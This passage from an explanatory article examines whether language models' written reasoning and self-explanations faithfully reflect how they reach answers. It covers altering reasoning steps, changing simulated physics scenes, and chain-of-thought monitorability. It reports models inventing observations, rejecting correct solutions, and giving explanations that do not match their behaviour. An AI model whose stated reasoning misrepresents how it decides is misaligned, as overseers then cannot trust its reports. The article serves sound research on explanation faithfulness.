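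Even a very useful explanation may not describe how the model works. Newton's law would let a reader predict the orbit model's answers, even though the model apparently hadn't learned it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) more cautiously uses simulatability to measure how useful explanations are.

### When the writing does the work

Written reasoning can still help a model reach its answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece becomes input for the next, so the model can use intermediate results it has written down in later steps. If a model can solve a long problem, such as Sim2Reason's spring question, only by writing out the steps, the steps are probably part of how it gets the answer.

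Several results are consistent with this, including GLM-4.1V's gain from its reasoning mode and Qwen3-30B's longer solutions after training. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared models that reason at length with models that don't. On tasks that reward step-by-step calculation, the models that reason at length recovered from errors in their reasoning two to three times as often as the others. When the reasoning contained at least one error, the answer was 39 percentage points more likely to be right if the model corrected itself. Part of that difference may be because mistakes on easier problems are easier to spot. On a set of logic questions that mainly reward pattern recognition, the models that don't reason at length did better.

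Longer reasoning is not always better. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles like those websites use to block bots. Models often settled on a wrong belief early and spent most of their reasoning building on it. An invented observation appeared in 58% of the shortest quarter of the reasoning texts and 85% of the longest quarter. Length alone could explain much of that rise, since doubling the length at a constant rate of invention would raise 58% to about 82%. But in 36 attempts, the model worked out the correct solution and then rejected it, and 86% of those attempts contained an invented observation.

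Researchers can test directly whether an answer depends on the written explanation by altering a step. Suppose a model writes that friction slows green at 2 m/s², that green can therefore slide 1 m, and that it will touch blue. A researcher changes the 2 to a 4 and has the model continue from there. Green could now slide only 0.5 m, too short to reach blue, so a model that uses its own working should answer "no". If it still answers "yes", the answer may not depend on the working. But the model may instead have corrected the altered number, so the researcher has to read what it writes next.

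Young describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the answers varied a lot from task to task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* mentions another study, in which altering a step no longer affected the answer after about 70% to 85% of the reasoning. The answer may therefore in effect be fixed before the model writes the last part of its reasoning.

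Some philosophers would count such text as reasoning regardless of the process that produced it. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. This argument is reasonable for a worked solution that reaches an answer the model couldn't otherwise reach, but it applies less well to an explanation the model writes after answering. Written steps may also become less revealing over time, since OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some design changes let models do more without them.

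### Changing the scene and asking again

Simulated scenes are good for testing explanations because researchers can change one number and know what should happen. If a model writes that friction was too weak to stop green within 0.8 m, researchers can raise the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 and ask again. The model should now answer "no" and write that friction stopped green before it reached blue.

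The same change in friction tests both the truth and the faithfulness of an explanation. Rerunning the simulator checks the claim about the scene, and asking the model again shows whether its answer depends on friction. If the model still answers "yes" at 0.3, its first explanation was true of the scene but didn't match its behaviour. Another model might explain that friction would have to exceed 0.35 to prevent the contact, then answer "yes" at 0.34 and "no" at 0.36. Its explanation would be wrong about the physics, since the real limit is 0.25, but would match its answers.

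Changing the scene once isn't enough to show that a model reasoned, because a shortcut can still give the right answer. Here is how the one-metre rule would do on five variations of the scene.

| Change to the scene | What happens | Answer from the one-metre rule |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of 0.3 | Green stops after 0.67 m, no contact | Yes (wrong) |
| Friction coefficient of 0.22 | Green could slide 0.91 m, contact | Yes (right) |
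| Red at 3 m/s and a gap of 1.5 m | Green could slide 2.25 m, contact | No (wrong) |
| Gap of 1.2 m | Green stops after 1 m, no contact | No (right) |
| Blue block painted yellow | Contact | Yes (right) |

Only two of the five changes expose the rule, but the other three catch different shortcuts. A model that reverses its answer whenever anything changes would be right about a coefficient of 0.3, but wrong about 0.22 and about the paint. A model that guessed would get all five answers right only about 3% of the time, and it would also need to give the right reasons in all five explanations.

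The model should answer each changed scene in a fresh session, where it can't see its earlier explanation. Otherwise it could base its new answer on that explanation, and a match between the two would show only that it can follow its own text. Researchers should also change some features that the explanation doesn't mention. If the explanation mentions only friction but the model's answer changes when the blocks change colour, the explanation has left out something that affected the answer.

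An explanation that passes these tests is good evidence that the model takes friction, speed and distance into account. The model might still be applying a memorised formula, and testing it on scenes with altered laws would help to reveal this. Its answers and explanations might also come from separate processes that usually agree. To rule that out, researchers need to change the written steps or the model's internal activity, as with the offset that probes can read from a tower picture, and check whether the answer and the explanation change together.
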